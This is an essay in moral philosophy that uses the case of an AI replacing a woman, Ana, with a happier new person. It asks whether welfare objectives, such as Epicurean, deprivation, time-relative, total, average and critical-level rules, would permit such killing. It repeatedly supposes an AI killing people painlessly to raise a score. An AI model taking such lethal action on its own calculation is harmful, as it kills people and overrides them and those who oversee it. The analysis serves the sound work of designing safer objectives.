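If Epicurus was wrong and Ana's death is bad for her, we should be able to say when it is bad for her, but philosophers have found this difficult. Nagel observes that Bach had more life than Schubert, but that Shakespeare has not so far had a larger share of death than Proust, even though he died about three centuries earlier. An Epicurean can argue that something that never makes us worse off is not bad for us.

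One answer is that the harm comes before death. George Pitcher suggested that a death months away may already thwart a desire someone has now. On this view, Ana, who is 39 and has plans for her fifties, is already worse off because the AI will kill her at 40. But her life at 39 is the same whether or not the AI later kills her, so no one could detect the harm from how she feels that year.

Julian Lamont places the harm at the moment of death, when it becomes certain that the person will not get the goods she would otherwise have had. The encyclopedia replies that catching an infection makes us worse off later, when we are ill, not when we catch it.

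That comparison suggests a third answer, which Neil Feit and Ben Bradley have defended. On their view, Ana is worse off during the years she would have enjoyed. At 60, for example, she would have scored 7. However, there is no Ana at 60. Some philosophers respond that past people are as real as present people, so we can truly say that Socrates lacks joy. But a bag of concrete lacks joy too, and it makes no sense to ask how well the bag is doing. Layard and Oparina's assumption that a dead person scores 0 has the same problem. It gives their sums sensible results, but it doesn't show that the dead have a level of wellbeing.

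Finally, the harm may fall at no particular time. Nagel thinks Ana's misfortune is that her life is over, and that we need not find a date for this. Fred Feldman thinks that if a death is bad for someone, that is a timeless truth about how two possible lives compare, like the truth that 6 is less than 7. Broome agrees that death harms us at no particular time but denies that this makes it harmless.

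This last answer seems the best of the four, since it does not require Ana to be worse off before anything has happened to her or after she no longer exists. It also suits an AI's objective, which ranks whole outcomes. A state score falls by 280 if Ana dies and nobody replaces her, and we can calculate that without deciding in which year her death was bad. The timing puzzle is therefore a poor reason to leave harm to the dead out of an objective.

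### Defences that attack the comparison

An Epicurean can still object to comparing Ana's actual life with one she never had. *Death does not harm the one who dies* questions how an imaginary better life could make it true that someone was harmed in this one. The possible world where the AI spares Ana contains a woman of 60, but the paper argues that once Ana is dead, we have no good reason to match that woman with anyone in the actual world.

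Nagel had already provided the basis for a reply. One person's possible lives can branch from a common beginning, and the woman of 60 is the one who shares Ana's first 40 years. The paper ends with the practical argument that, since it is better to live without fear, we should conclude that death is no harm. That may comfort someone who has to die anyway, but it doesn't help an agent decide whether to kill.

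Frugé, in *Epicureanism and Skepticism about Practical Reason*, thinks the most plausible Epicurean view is that no merely possible state of affairs can be good or bad for the person who dies. Frugé objects that this restriction undermines practical reasoning in general. Choosing means comparing options, and at most one of them will become real. An AI that could not count what Ana would have had if it spared her would be ignoring the kind of information it uses for every other decision.

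Rubio, in *Death's Shadow Lightened*, defends the more modest position that the harm of death is either nonexistent or ordinary. If the harm is ordinary, Ana would still have some protection, since ordinary harms also count against an action.

The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, argued separately that since we are not troubled by the ages before our birth, when we did not exist, we should not be troubled by the ages after our death. Nagel answers that Ana could have lived past 40, but anyone born much earlier than she was would have been somebody else. Rosenbaum replies that if the date of our birth is essential to who we are, the date of our death should be too. This is hard to believe, because we can easily imagine Ana at 60, and doctors who save a patient's life do not turn the patient into someone else.

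### Why would killing still be wrong?

Most people reject the Epicurean view because of what it implies about murder. In *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, McMahan assumes that how wrong a killing is usually depends on how bad death is for the victim. If death is never bad for the victim, an Epicurean needs another explanation of why killing is wrong. Futility Closet's *The Dark Side* (2016) quotes the philosopher John Martin Fischer, who asks what reason an Epicurean would have not to kill a hermit instantly and painlessly if no one would ever find out. The same question applies to Ana, because with a substitute in her house, she will be missed about as little as a hermit.

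Simon Cushing mentions an even stranger result, that attempted murder is worse for the victim than successful murder. On this view, Julius Caesar would not have been harmed if he had died before he could speak to Brutus. Cushing doesn't think such oddities refute the view if nobody can find a fault in the argument for it. But they would matter in practice, because an AI with a state score loses points if Ana wakes up frightened while it is killing her and loses none if she dies without waking. It therefore has a reason to become good at killing.

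Many Epicureans explain why killing is wrong by its effects on other people. Rosenbaum has no theory of killing but points out that a person's being dead may still be bad for others. *In Defence of Euthanasia* argues that killing people against their wishes makes others feel more vulnerable, which was roughly Bentham's view. Suits, in *Epicurus and the Singularity of Death*, disputes that there can be a right to life and holds that trying to kill someone is wrong because it may cause suffering, both to a victim who survives with injuries and to those who lose someone they value.

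None of this helps Ana if the AI is competent. In a dispute with Fischer about betrayal, Suits wrote that firing a gun is no longer incautious once the right precautions are in place. He thought the same of a betrayal if someone reliably prevented all its bad consequences. By that reasoning, a killing with no risk of pain, failure or discovery should lose what made it wrong. Epicurus thought that nobody could live pleasantly without living justly, but that appeals to the killer's own peace of mind, which an AI may not have.

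David Hershenov accepts that being dead is not a harm, but holds that more life would have been a benefit, and that killing is wrong because it prevents the victim from enjoying that extra life. This would explain why secretly replacing Ana is wrong, since she would have enjoyed her next 40 years and the new person's enjoyment does not benefit her. It is doubtful, though, whether an Epicurean can consistently say this. Hershenov denies that the dead are deprived of anything, because he thinks they are not in any state at all. If that is right, it is hard to see how they can be prevented from enjoying anything either.

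*Is Death Bad or Just Less Good?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2012) discusses a paper by Aaron Smuts, who holds that death can be less good than living on without being bad. Winning $100,000 is less good than winning a million, but it isn't bad, as losing your savings would be. On this view, there can still be a reason to spare Ana, since her life would have been better if it had gone on. But that reason seems too weak to explain why murder is wrong. We don't usually think someone wrongs us by giving us $100,000 when they could have given a million, and the AI seems to have done something much worse to Ana.

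Mikel Burley suggests that the wrongness of killing is a basic moral certainty, something we are entitled to believe without further justification. Neither secrecy nor a substitute's happiness affects such a certainty. But most people are about equally certain that death is bad for the person who dies, and Epicureans ask them to give that up. We also need some explanation of why it is wrong to kill a person and not a dust mite. And our certainty comes from ordinary killings, in which nobody takes the victim's place, so it may be less firm when an exact duplicate does. Designers who agreed with Burley would have to add a rule against killing to the AI's objective, because no calculation of welfare would produce one.

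Burkhardt (2020), in *Death is Nothing!*, defends Epicurus's argument but maintains that its moral implications are less unpleasant than people fear, because even a convinced Epicurean cannot completely rule out being wrong. If death does harm people, we have a reason not to kill them, so the mere possibility that it does gives us some reason now. Similarly, a blindfolded child has a reason not to swing a stick at a piñata if a friend might be within reach. The friend's interest in not being hurt counts even if she turns out to be too far away to hit.

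This reason does not depend on anyone noticing that Ana has gone, but it may not be strong enough. Suppose an AI counts the possible harm to Ana as a loss of 280 points, on top of any change in total happiness, and thinks there is a 10% chance that Epicurus was wrong. The expected harm is 28 points, less than the 40 points gained from the new person, so the AI goes ahead with the replacement. It would spare Ana only if it put the chance above one in seven. Burkhardt claims only that there is some reason against killing, which other reasons may outweigh. Sasaki, in *死の悪のエピクロス主義と殺人の不正さ*, a Japanese paper on Epicureanism and the wrongness of killing, finds four problems with the argument. Sasaki concludes that Epicureans still cannot adequately explain why killing is wrong, and that this is reason enough to reject their view.

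An AI whose only goal is a state score would not make this calculation. Uncertainty about whether a substitute feels anything can change what it does, because the answer affects the score. Doubt about whether the score leaves out a kind of harm would give it no reason to act differently. Its designers, however, can take that doubt into account when they choose the objective. Even if they are fairly sure that Epicurus was right, Burkhardt's argument gives them some reason to include the harm to Ana.

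## The loss to the person who dies

Most philosophers who think Epicurus was wrong answer him by comparing two possible lives. On the deprivation account, Ana's death is bad for her because she would otherwise have had more good years, and a subtraction gives the size of the harm:

badness of a death for someone = their lifetime welfare without that death − their lifetime welfare with it

For Ana this is 560 − 280, a loss of 280 points. The substitute's feelings are not part of Ana's life, so she loses 280 whether a new person, an empty imitation or nobody takes her place. She also loses 280 if an exact duplicate replaces her, provided the duplicate is not Ana.

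The central idea, which Nagel set out in a 1970 essay, is that death is bad because of what it takes away, not because of what being dead is like. In 1991 Fred Feldman extended the idea to any event. To measure what an event is worth to someone, we compare their actual life with their life in the nearest possible world without the event, the one otherwise most like ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dentist filling a tooth. The drill hurts, but without the filling the patient would have had months of toothache, so the visit is good for the patient overall. Ben Bradley, who holds that the harm occurs during the years Ana would have enjoyed, makes the same comparison and would reach the same total.

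The formula doesn't specify what makes a life good. A hedonist would count Ana's lost pleasure, and a desire theorist would count her unfulfilled plans. The formula also allows death to be good for someone. In the encyclopedia's main example, Hilda dies painlessly at 25, when she would otherwise have had 25 good years followed by five bad ones. At 7 points for a good year and −3 for a bad one, she loses 160 points by dying. If the 25 years had been bad and the last five good, dying would have left her 40 points better off.

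### Why Ana's loss does not protect her

The deprivation account answers Epicurus, but it doesn't stop the AI from replacing Ana. The formula compares one of Ana's possible lives with another. It doesn't tell us how to compare her loss with what happens to somebody else. An objective that adds up everyone's lifetime welfare can include her loss in full:

change in total = −280 (Ana's loss) + 320 (the new person's life) = +40

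The AI still prefers the new person, as it does with a state score. Designers who found Nagel convincing could add the deprivation account to such an objective without changing any of its rankings.

People often accept that a loss is real but think that something else outweighs it. Suppose a hospital has a single dose of a drug, which can save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. Doctors who save the five can still believe that the other patient loses something by dying. Likewise, someone can agree that Ana has lost 40 good years and still think the exchange worthwhile. Anyone who thinks it isn't worthwhile needs a reason beyond the deprivation account.

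A person can hold that death is bad because of what it takes away without accepting the narrow individual-affecting view, which is a separate rule about whose welfare counts. The two may seem linked because the formula doesn't work for the new person. If the AI never makes her, she has no other life to compare with the one she gets. An objective that counted only comparative gains and losses would therefore record Ana's loss of 280 points and no gain to offset it, but the designers would have to add that restriction.

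### Deaths that cost little and benefits that never come

Suppose Ana had an undetected heart condition that would have killed her the next day. The AI then takes one day from her, worth 7 ÷ 365, or about 0.02 points. McMahan, in *Introduction: Utilitarianism and Interests*, describes a similar victim, a man who has at most a day to live and will spend it lying in bed. Killing him still seems seriously wrong. McMahan explains this by the killer's failure to respect him as an autonomous person, rather than by what he loses. If that is right, deprivation can't be the only reason killing is wrong. An objective that relied on it would give dying people almost no protection, and replacing them would score especially well. Here the AI would gain 320 points and lose 0.02.

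A harder problem arises when something else was about to kill the victim anyway. *Death and the Value of Life* (McMahan 1988) discusses these deaths, which philosophers call causally overdetermined. Suppose a second AI was waiting to kill Ana a minute after the first. If the first had held back, she would have lived one minute longer, so its act seems to have deprived her of one minute of life. The second AI never acted, yet Ana is dead at 40, and it is odd to say that nobody did her any serious harm.

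The answer depends on which alternative we choose. Ana has lost a minute compared with the world where the first AI does nothing, and 40 years compared with the world where nobody tries to kill her. In conversation we can usually tell which comparison someone means, but an AI's objective needs a fixed one. If the objective penalized harm relative to what would have happened otherwise, the first AI's penalty would be tiny. If a single AI controlled both threats, comparing all its available outcomes would restore the figure of 280, since it could leave Ana alone. Two independent AIs might each be unable to save her.

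The formula can also imply harm where there seems to be none. The encyclopedia points out that most of us would have better lives if we were brilliant, rich or beautiful, but we don't usually think that being ordinary harms us. In another example, a friend is about to give you a winning lottery ticket but has a stroke and dies first. Your life is much worse than it would have been, but it sounds wrong to say that your friend's death harmed you. Epicureans can use such cases to argue that Ana's missing years are also just a benefit she did not get.

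Kai Draper thinks Feldman made a common mistake by calculating the value of a death and concluding from the result that death is often a misfortune. A difference between two lives may be large without being something to lament. Nagel suggests that missing a possibility is a misfortune only if the possibility was realistic enough, and Draper suggests that the harmless cases involve benefits that were very unlikely. According to the encyclopedia, having some goods may also simply be unimportant, but this reply faces a difficulty, because if someone is a genius against all the odds, taking that away would surely harm them.

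Under these replies, Ana's loss still counts as a real misfortune, because a healthy woman of 40 can ordinarily expect to live another 40 years. The replies work less well for an AI that can make unlikely benefits likely. Suppose it could give Ana a drug that extended her life from 80 to 120 with no drop in wellbeing. If it withheld the drug, she would lose 280 points, exactly as many as if she were killed at 40. Withholding the drug might be a serious harm, but most people would still see a difference between that and killing her, and the formula does not account for that difference.

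### Newborns and the time-relative interest account

If the badness of a death depends only on the good life lost, the youngest victims lose most. A newborn who would have lived to 80 at Ana's level loses 560 points, twice as much as Ana. In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, McMahan applies this reasoning to deaths before birth. McMahan believes that we begin to exist when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, sometime between 22 and 28 weeks. By the formula, a fetus that dies at 28 weeks loses more than someone who dies as a teenager, but McMahan finds it hard to believe that the fetus's death is worse.

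The issue matters in practice because the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the harm that diseases do worldwide, uses the plain deprivation formula and starts counting lives at birth. McMahan says this implies that saving a certain number of very premature infants should take priority over saving a larger number of ten-year-olds, and calls that a terrible mistake.

McMahan's alternative is the time-relative interest account. It borrows an idea from Derek Parfit, who argued that our reason to care about our own future is not simply that the future person will be us. What matters is how closely that person will be connected to us by memory, character, beliefs, desires and intentions. These ties come in degrees and usually weaken with time. So the misfortune of a death depends on how good the lost years would have been and also on how strongly the victim was tied to the person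 who would have lived them:

time-relative loss = Σₜ (strength of tie to year t) × (welfare in year t)

McMahan gives no numbers, but suppose the strength of a person's ties to their future runs from 0 to 1, and Ana's averages 0.9 for the next 20 years and 0.6 for the 20 after that. Her loss is then 20 × 7 × 0.9 plus 20 × 7 × 0.6, or 126 + 84 = 210 points instead of 280. If a newborn's ties to its future average only 0.1, its loss is 56 points instead of 560. Ana's death now counts as much worse than the newborn's, as most people would expect.

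This account makes Ana easier to replace. If the AI discounts her years but counts the new person's at full value, the exchange gains 110 points instead of 40. If it applies the same weights to both women, the new person's years are worth 240 and the gain is 30. McMahan did not design the account for such sums, but designers who adopted it because it handles infant deaths better would not be protecting Ana.

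The account also seems to permit injuring a fetus, because a fetus has only a weak interest in its later life. McMahan replies that injuring a fetus frustrates the strong interests that the same individual will have for decades afterwards, whereas killing it frustrates only the weak interest it has now, because it will never have any others. An objective based on this reply would treat painlessly killing a fetus as less bad than injuring it.

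McMahan now thinks the reply fails in many cases. A woman born with spina bifida might have had a better life without it, but she would probably have had a different partner, children and work. Since she cares about the people and projects she actually has, she may have no reason to wish for the other life.

John Broome (2019) raises a different objection in *The Badness of Dying Early*, arguing that on one reading the account leads to inconsistent comparisons. A life in three stages worth 1, −1 and 4 has a total of 4, so it seems better than a life of 1, 1 and 1, which in turn seems better than a life that ends after the first stage. But suppose a person in the first stage of the 1, −1, 4 life has a tie of 0.9 to the second stage and only 0.2 to the third. The rest of her life is then worth −0.9 + 0.8, or −0.1, to her now. It would therefore be better for her to die after the first stage,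 which makes the ranking circular.

McMahan rejects that reading and denies that the comparisons form a circle, because the first two are about how good whole lives are, while the last is about what is in someone's interest at a particular time. This defence is reasonable, but it limits how an AI could use the account. McMahan says explicitly that the account does not measure how much worse a death makes the outcome. A welfare objective has to rank outcomes, so its designers could not simply add time-relative losses to it and expect a consistent ranking.

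### What the choice does to a published estimate

Charity evaluators already have to choose between these accounts. *The elephant in the bednet* (Plant, McGuire and Dupret, 2022), a study for the Happier Lives Institute, compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides insecticide-treated bed nets, with two charities that mainly improve lives. StrongMinds offers group therapy for depression, and GiveDirectly gives cash to poor families. The study measures all three in WELLBYs, or points of life satisfaction multiplied by years.

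Plant and colleagues assume that the average person who dies of malaria is 20 and would otherwise have lived to 70, with a life satisfaction of 4.95 out of 10. On the deprivation account, preventing one death is therefore worth 4.95 × 50, or about 247 WELLBYs. Bed nets prevent a death for every $3,000 spent, which comes to about 83 WELLBYs per $1,000. Less grief and higher later incomes add about 7, for a total of 90.

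For the time-relative account, they assume that psychological ties grow steadily from six months after conception until they are complete at the age of 5, 15 or 25. Saving a five-year-old who would live another 65 years counts as 65 years if the ties are complete at 5, 21 if they are complete at 15, and only 12 if they are complete at 25. The choice of age matters a great deal for malaria, since 58% of the people it kills are under five. It would make no difference to Ana, because the discount in this simplified model depends only on age at death, and at 40 she is past all three ages.

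| Account of death's badness | Bed nets, WELLBYs per $1,000 | Compared with therapy, at 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Deprivation | 90 | 1.2 times as much |
| Time-relative, ties complete at 5 | 56 | 0.7 times as much |
| Time-relative, ties complete at 25 | 41 | 0.5 times as much |
| Epicurean | About 7 | 0.1 times as much |

GiveDirectly produces 8 WELLBYs per $1,000 on every view of death. On the Epicurean view, bed nets are valuable only because they prevent grief and raise incomes, so adopting that view cuts their estimated value by more than nine tenths. According to the study's summary, bed nets are 1.3 times as cost-effective as therapy under the most favourable assumptions, but its detailed figures give a ratio of 1.16.

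All the figures in the table assume that a life satisfaction of 0 is the neutral point, the level at which being alive is neither good nor bad for someone. If the neutral point is 5, a person at 4.95 loses nothing by dying, and the benefit of saving their life is slightly negative. Bed nets rank above therapy only on the deprivation account and only if the neutral point is below 1.

Researchers disagree widely about where the neutral point is. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, collect survey results that range from 0.56 to 6.05, with an average of 2.82. The lowest comes from people in Ghana and Kenya who said at what level life becomes worse than dying. The highest comes from a survey, probably in Britain, about the minimum level at which an extra year of life would be acceptable.

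So far we have treated 0 as the neutral point. If it were 5, Ana's 40 years at 7 would be worth 80 points and the new person's 40 years at 8 would be worth 120. The gap stays at 40 points wherever we put the neutral point, because both women live for the same number of years. The choice of neutral point therefore affects how much Ana loses, but not which of the two scores higher under a total-welfare objective.

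The Happier Lives Institute has since lowered its estimate for therapy through StrongMinds from 77 WELLBYs per $1,000 to about 40, or $24.77 per WELLBY (Plant, McGuire and colleagues, *Giving to others*, 2025). The bed net estimate may also be out of date. When Giving What We Can's staff reran the 2022 malaria model with assumptions from one of the Institute's newer studies, the result rose substantially, to a very uncertain figure comparable to those of the Institute's top charities (*Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, 2025).

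The increase came from the nets' effects on the lives of people who survive, so even an Epicurean would have to count it. The Happier Lives Institute agreed that its assumptions were inconsistent but thought it too early to conclude that these effects are large. The evidence comes from only two studies of mid-twentieth-century malaria campaigns, in the United States and India, which measured income, not wellbeing. The institute's *Research Agenda* for 2026 includes a new analysis of bed nets. Until that appears, the 2022 figures are better evidence of how much the choice of account matters than of which charity to support.

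In all these calculations, benefits to others can offset one person's death. *Giving to others* estimates that StrongMinds produces 1.8 WELLBYs for each person it treats, including the effects on their household. On the deprivation account, treating about 138 people for depression is therefore worth as much as preventing one average malaria death. Plant and colleagues are comparing ways to help people, not excusing killing. But an AI that maximised the same total would treat a death it caused like one it failed to prevent, and enough benefits to other people would offset either.

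## Whether a new person's good life can cancel that loss

The depressed patients whose recovery might outweigh Ana's death would exist whatever the AI did, but the new person exists only because the AI creates her to replace Ana. Without her 320 points, the replacement would simply be a loss. The designers of a welfare objective therefore have to decide whether creating one life can make up for taking another.

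The question first came up in arguments about meat. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen mocked people who became vegetarians out of kindness to animals. "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon," he wrote, since without that demand farmers would breed no pigs. In *Taking Life*, a chapter of the textbook *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) calls this the replaceability argument. It assumes that killing an animal does no net harm if the killer also creates another whose life is as pleasant as the rest of the dead animal's life would have been.

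Singer thinks anyone who wants the greatest possible total of happiness has to accept in principle that a new person's good life can cancel the loss, because on their view sentient beings matter only as places where good experiences happen. They are like containers, and breaking one does no harm if its contents can be moved to another without spilling. He warns against taking the comparison too seriously, since pleasure, unlike a liquid, cannot exist apart from someone who feels it.

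The argument also justifies more than its defenders want. If only the total counts, we might have to replace most human beings with a much larger number of small, happy animals. And if animals are replaceable, so are human beings with similar minds. Singer imagines parents who order a clone of each child, engineered so that its mind never develops beyond an infant's. The clones live contentedly until surgeons kill them painlessly for their organs, and the sale of the organs pays for more clones. Someone who defends humane farming because the animals would otherwise never have lived could defend this practice for the same reason.

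### Singer's line between animals and persons

Singer nonetheless thinks that persons are not replaceable, because they are aware of themselves as existing over time. A merely conscious animal has no sense of its own past or future. If someone killed such animals in their sleep and new ones woke up in their place, the animals' own perspective would be the same as if they had slept through the night. Ana went to bed with plans for her fifties. Her death frustrates those plans, and Singer concludes that the birth of someone else is not enough to make up for that.

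One commentator on Singer's chapter points out that a cow walking towards greener grass wants something she can get only if she is still alive in a minute. Killing her on the way frustrates that desire, even if she has no concept of death. This doesn't change Ana's case, because she has desires about the next 40 years, but it suggests that replaceability comes in degrees.

Singer reached this position in stages. According to *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (1995), he had once suggested maximising total happiness for beings without self-awareness, but for persons, counting only those who already exist or will exist anyway. He dropped this combination in the second edition of *Practical Ethics* because he thought preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy preferences rather than produce pleasure, could distinguish persons from other beings on its own. On that view, killing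 someone who wants to live is wrong unless other preferences outweigh hers.

### Hart's challenge and the debit view

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart saw a gap in this defence when he reviewed the first edition. Preference utilitarianism still requires us to maximise something. If other people's preferences can outweigh Ana's wish to go on living, why can't those of a person the AI creates to replace her? The new person wants to live just as strongly, and her preference is satisfied.

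Singer answers that satisfying a desire someone already has is very different from creating a desire in order to satisfy it. We give water to thirsty people, but we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. We sometimes take a walk to work up an appetite, but only because we already want the pleasure of a good dinner. Singer proposes treating each new desire as a debt in a moral ledger. Satisfying the desire only brings the balance back to where it was before.

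On this debit view, the new person's desires create debits, and satisfying them only cancels those debits, so her life adds nothing. Ana's wish to live remains a debit, and the AI could create a thousand satisfied people without reducing it. The view also explains why most of us think it wrong to have a child who will be miserable but don't think anyone has a duty to have a child who will be happy. Having the miserable child would create debits that nobody could cancel, while having the happy child would leave the total unchanged.

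This view implies that it would have been better if none of us had ever existed, because nobody gets everything they want and so every life leaves some debts unpaid. Singer calls this a serious objection and responds by comparing two imaginary universes. One contains no sentient life. The other contains billions of people who love, work, learn and make music as good as Mozart's, though they die with some desires unfulfilled. It seems obvious to him that the second is better. He concludes that some things have value that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and that this value can justify having children. But he admits that it is hard to know what to do when this value conflicts with the value of satisfying preferences.

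Leslie Francis, responding to the chapter, pointed out that this makes Ana replaceable again. A utilitarian lets good outweigh bad, so unless a frustrated desire has absolute weight, enough happiness elsewhere can justify frustrating it. McMahan argues that Singer's theory therefore cannot both protect Ana and permit people to have children. Suppose a new person will die with unfulfilled desires worth −50, and the love, knowledge and pleasure in her life are worth 320. Creating her is permissible only if the 320 can outweigh the 50. But if value of that kind can outweigh frustrated desires, then enough of it can outweigh Ana's desire to live. Singer could block this by giving frustrated desires lexical priority, so that no amount of other value ever makes up for them. The 320 could not then outweigh the 50 either, and having children would be wrong.

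McMahan also thinks that thirst is a misleading example. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams between conditional desires, which matter only if we are going to be alive anyway, and categorical desires, which give us a reason to stay alive. Wanting a drink of water is normally conditional, while wanting to see one's children grow up is categorical. Babies have no categorical desires, but people acquire them as they mature. If fulfilling these desires only brought us back to neutral, no life could be better than neutral, which is a strange result for a theory that says our good consists in getting what we want.

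New desires also seem to keep a life going well, because someone who kept achieving their aims and never formed new ones would eventually have nothing left to strive for. Singer might say that new aims are welcome because they serve an older desire to go on having a good life. McMahan replies that on the debit view a good life could consist only of fulfilling existing desires, so this older desire would give no reason to form new ones.

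These objections seem decisive against the debit view, but they also make it harder to explain why a new person's good life can't cancel Ana's loss. If fulfilling a categorical desire is a positive good, it is good in the new person's life too, and Hart's question has no answer.

### Why the theory of wellbeing does not settle it

Singer has since given up preference utilitarianism for hedonism. Delon observes that this makes persons replaceable too, though less easily than animals, because their lives are richer and killing them has more side effects. McMahan doubts that Singer's switch changed anything. He argues that the verdict on replaceability depends on whether a theory is impersonal or individual-affecting, and we can check this by varying one feature at a time.

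| | Counts good in anyone's life | Counts only people who exist either way |
|---|---|---|
| Good is pleasure | Replacement wins, 600 to 560 | Ana wins, 560 to 280 |
| Good is fulfilled desire | Replacement wins, 600 to 560 | Ana wins, 560 to 280 |

The figures for fulfilled desire are based on the assumptions that it rises and falls with pleasure and that fulfilling a desire is a positive good. The result is the same in every row of a column, but it reverses from one column to the next.

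Singer's main argument against the right-hand column comes from Derek Parfit. One woman is three months pregnant and learns that her child will have a serious disability unless she takes a harmless pill. Another is about to conceive and learns that her child will have the same disability unless she waits three months. The first doesn't take the pill, and the second doesn't wait. Most people think they act equally wrongly, but only the pregnant woman's child can complain, because the other woman would have had a different child if she had waited. To explain what she did wrong, we have to take account of people whose existence depends on her choice, and Singer regards this as a step towards accepting replaceability.

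McMahan agrees about the two women but denies that their case supports replacement. The woman who should have waited has one child whatever she decides, whereas replacing Ana means that two people exist at different times instead of one. McMahan compares saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, with creating someone who will live to 60. Each choice yields 60 good years, yet it is hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons to do either. One can therefore hold that people who are going to create someone should create the person who would have the better life, and still deny that creating someone makes up for a death.

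The new person may still benefit from being created. McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, accepts that existing cannot be better for her than never existing, since there would have been nobody for whom non-existence was worse. But existing can still be good for her, which makes it a noncomparative benefit. It is hard to say how much this benefit weighs against Ana's comparative loss.

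In the 2025 paper, McMahan's answer depends on the same psychological ties as his account of how bad a death is. A fetus late in pregnancy has only weak ties to its future. McMahan thinks that if it has an incurable condition that will make its life short and poor, a couple may have a reason to end the pregnancy and conceive a healthier child instead. Ana's ties to her future are strong, so creating one happier person would almost never justify killing her, but creating enough of them might. McMahan gives this as one reason for rejecting every form of utilitarianism, and relies on a constraint against killing to protect her.

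### Ana's case under six rules

Population ethics studies how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. *Life Extension versus Replacement* (Arrhenius 2008) compares two outcomes. In one, five billion people live for 100 years, and then another five billion replace them and live for 100 years. In the other, the original five billion live for 200 years. Every year is equally good for whoever lives it, so total welfare is the same. Many people think the longer lives are better, and would think so even if the total were somewhat lower. Arrhenius examines rules that might support this judgement.

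Ana's case has the same structure, except that the replacement produces slightly more welfare. If we leave aside Carl and everyone else, the main rules give these results.

| Rule | Ana lives to 80 | New person takes over at 40 | Replacement ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 560 | 600 | Yes |
| Average per life | 560 | 300 | No |
| Average per year lived | 7 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Critical level *k* | 560 − *k* | 600 − 2*k* | If *k* is below 40 |
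| Total minus weighted harm | 560 | 600 − 280*w* | If *w* is below 1/7 |
| Only people who exist either way | 560 | 280 | No |

The total rule has many defenders, despite what it implies about Ana. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) explain in *Population Ethics* that several impossibility theorems prove that no rule can satisfy every condition that seems obviously right. A rule's defenders can therefore accept one unwelcome result to avoid others. The total rule favours the new person, which is evidence against it, but every rule that protects Ana also has unwelcome results.

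If the AI maximizes average wellbeing, whether it replaces Ana depends on what it averages over. If it averages over whole lives, it compares one life of 560 with two lives that average 300, and it leaves Ana alone. If it averages over years lived, replacing her raises the average from 7 to 7.5. An engineer who tracked the mean wellbeing of everyone alive each year would be averaging over years, perhaps without realizing it. That average also rises when the AI kills anyone whose remaining years would fall below it, even if nobody takes their place.

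The average per life has problems too. If the world contained one person in agony, adding a million people in very slightly milder agony would improve the average. The rule also ranks a world with a single ecstatic person above one with ten billion people who are almost as happy. Chappell and his co-authors report that very few moral philosophers support the rule. Ana's protection also depends on how other people are doing. In a large population, replacing her raises the average if the other lives average less than about 40 points, so she would be at risk in a world where most people died young or lived badly.

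### Charging for each additional life

Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount, *k*, from each person's lifetime welfare before adding up the results. A new life improves the outcome only if its welfare is above *k*. Broome has defended a view of this kind. In Arrhenius's example, it favours the longer lives because the outcome with replacement contains five billion more lives, and *k* is subtracted for each.

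Replacing Ana also means one extra life, so any level above 40 points rules it out. That threshold seems modest, at about as much welfare as she has in six years, because it is only the difference between the new person's 320 points and the 280 that Ana loses. If Ana had the undetected heart condition and would have died the next day, she would lose almost nothing, and *k* would have to be nearly 320 to rule out replacing her. *k* would also have to be higher than 40 if the AI could create several people with the resources that Ana uses. Two new people with 320 points each would be enough to justify her death at *k* = 100, and 15 would be enough at *k* = 300. Only a level of 320 or more rules out replacing her however many such people the AI could create.

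Arrhenius makes this point with an example of Broome's, in which a couple can either prolong their child's life or have another baby. If they don't have the baby, their child will live for 80 very good years. If they do, the baby will live for 80 such years, but the older child will die at 41. Even if the critical level equals 40 very good years, the couple should have the baby under the rule.

A high critical level has an ugly consequence, which Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion. Set *k* at 320, and suppose the AI must add one of two groups to the population. The first is 100 people with 300 points each, more than Ana has had by the age of 40. Each falls 20 short of the critical level, so together they lower the value of the outcome by 2,000. The second is five people whose lives are worth −50 each. Each falls 370 short, so together they lower the value by only 1,850. Under this rule,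 the AI should add the five people whose lives are not worth living rather than the 100 whose lives are good.

Arrhenius also proves a stronger version. However many people suffer, and however badly, the rule ranks some larger population of people with good lives below them. *Population Ethics* objects that the name is misleading, because the rule treats some good lives as bad rather than treating misery as good. That correction is fair, but it doesn't make the ranking easier to accept.

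A critical range is supposed to avoid this by using a band of levels instead of one. Adding a life within the band makes the outcome neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good. To avoid the Sadistic Conclusion, the band has to start no higher than 0, the level of a neutral life. Suppose it runs from 0 to 100. Replacing Ana is better than sparing her at critical levels below 40 and worse at levels above 40, so the two outcomes are incomparable. The AI would then have no welfare-based reason either to kill her or to spare her.

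Arrhenius thinks most people prefer extending lives because they don't want to make anyone worse off when nobody else benefits. A further difficulty is that the critical level doesn't reflect this concern. It favours concentrating welfare in fewer lives, even when entirely different people would exist in the two outcomes. It also favours concentrating misery, since it ranks five billion people suffering for 200 years as better than ten billion suffering equally intensely for 100.

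This does not protect Ana if the AI is going to create somebody in any case. Suppose it can let Ana live to 80 and create someone with a life worth 280, or kill Ana at 40 and create a different person with a life worth 561. Including Ana's own life, the totals are 840 and 841. Two people exist either way, so the rule subtracts 2*k* from both totals, and killing Ana scores higher at every critical level.

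### Giving extra weight to harm

A more direct approach is to count it against an outcome if someone is worse off in it than she could have been. Arrhenius calls this Comparativism. Only someone who exists in both outcomes can suffer this kind of harm, so it covers Ana's loss of 280 points but never applies to the new person. If *w* is the weight given to comparative harm, then

value of an outcome = total welfare − *w* × total comparative harm

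With *w* = 1, the replacement is worth 600 − 280 = 320, much less than Ana's survival. The rule also favors her survival when the AI will create someone anyway, since 841 minus even a small penalty for the harm to Ana is less than 840.

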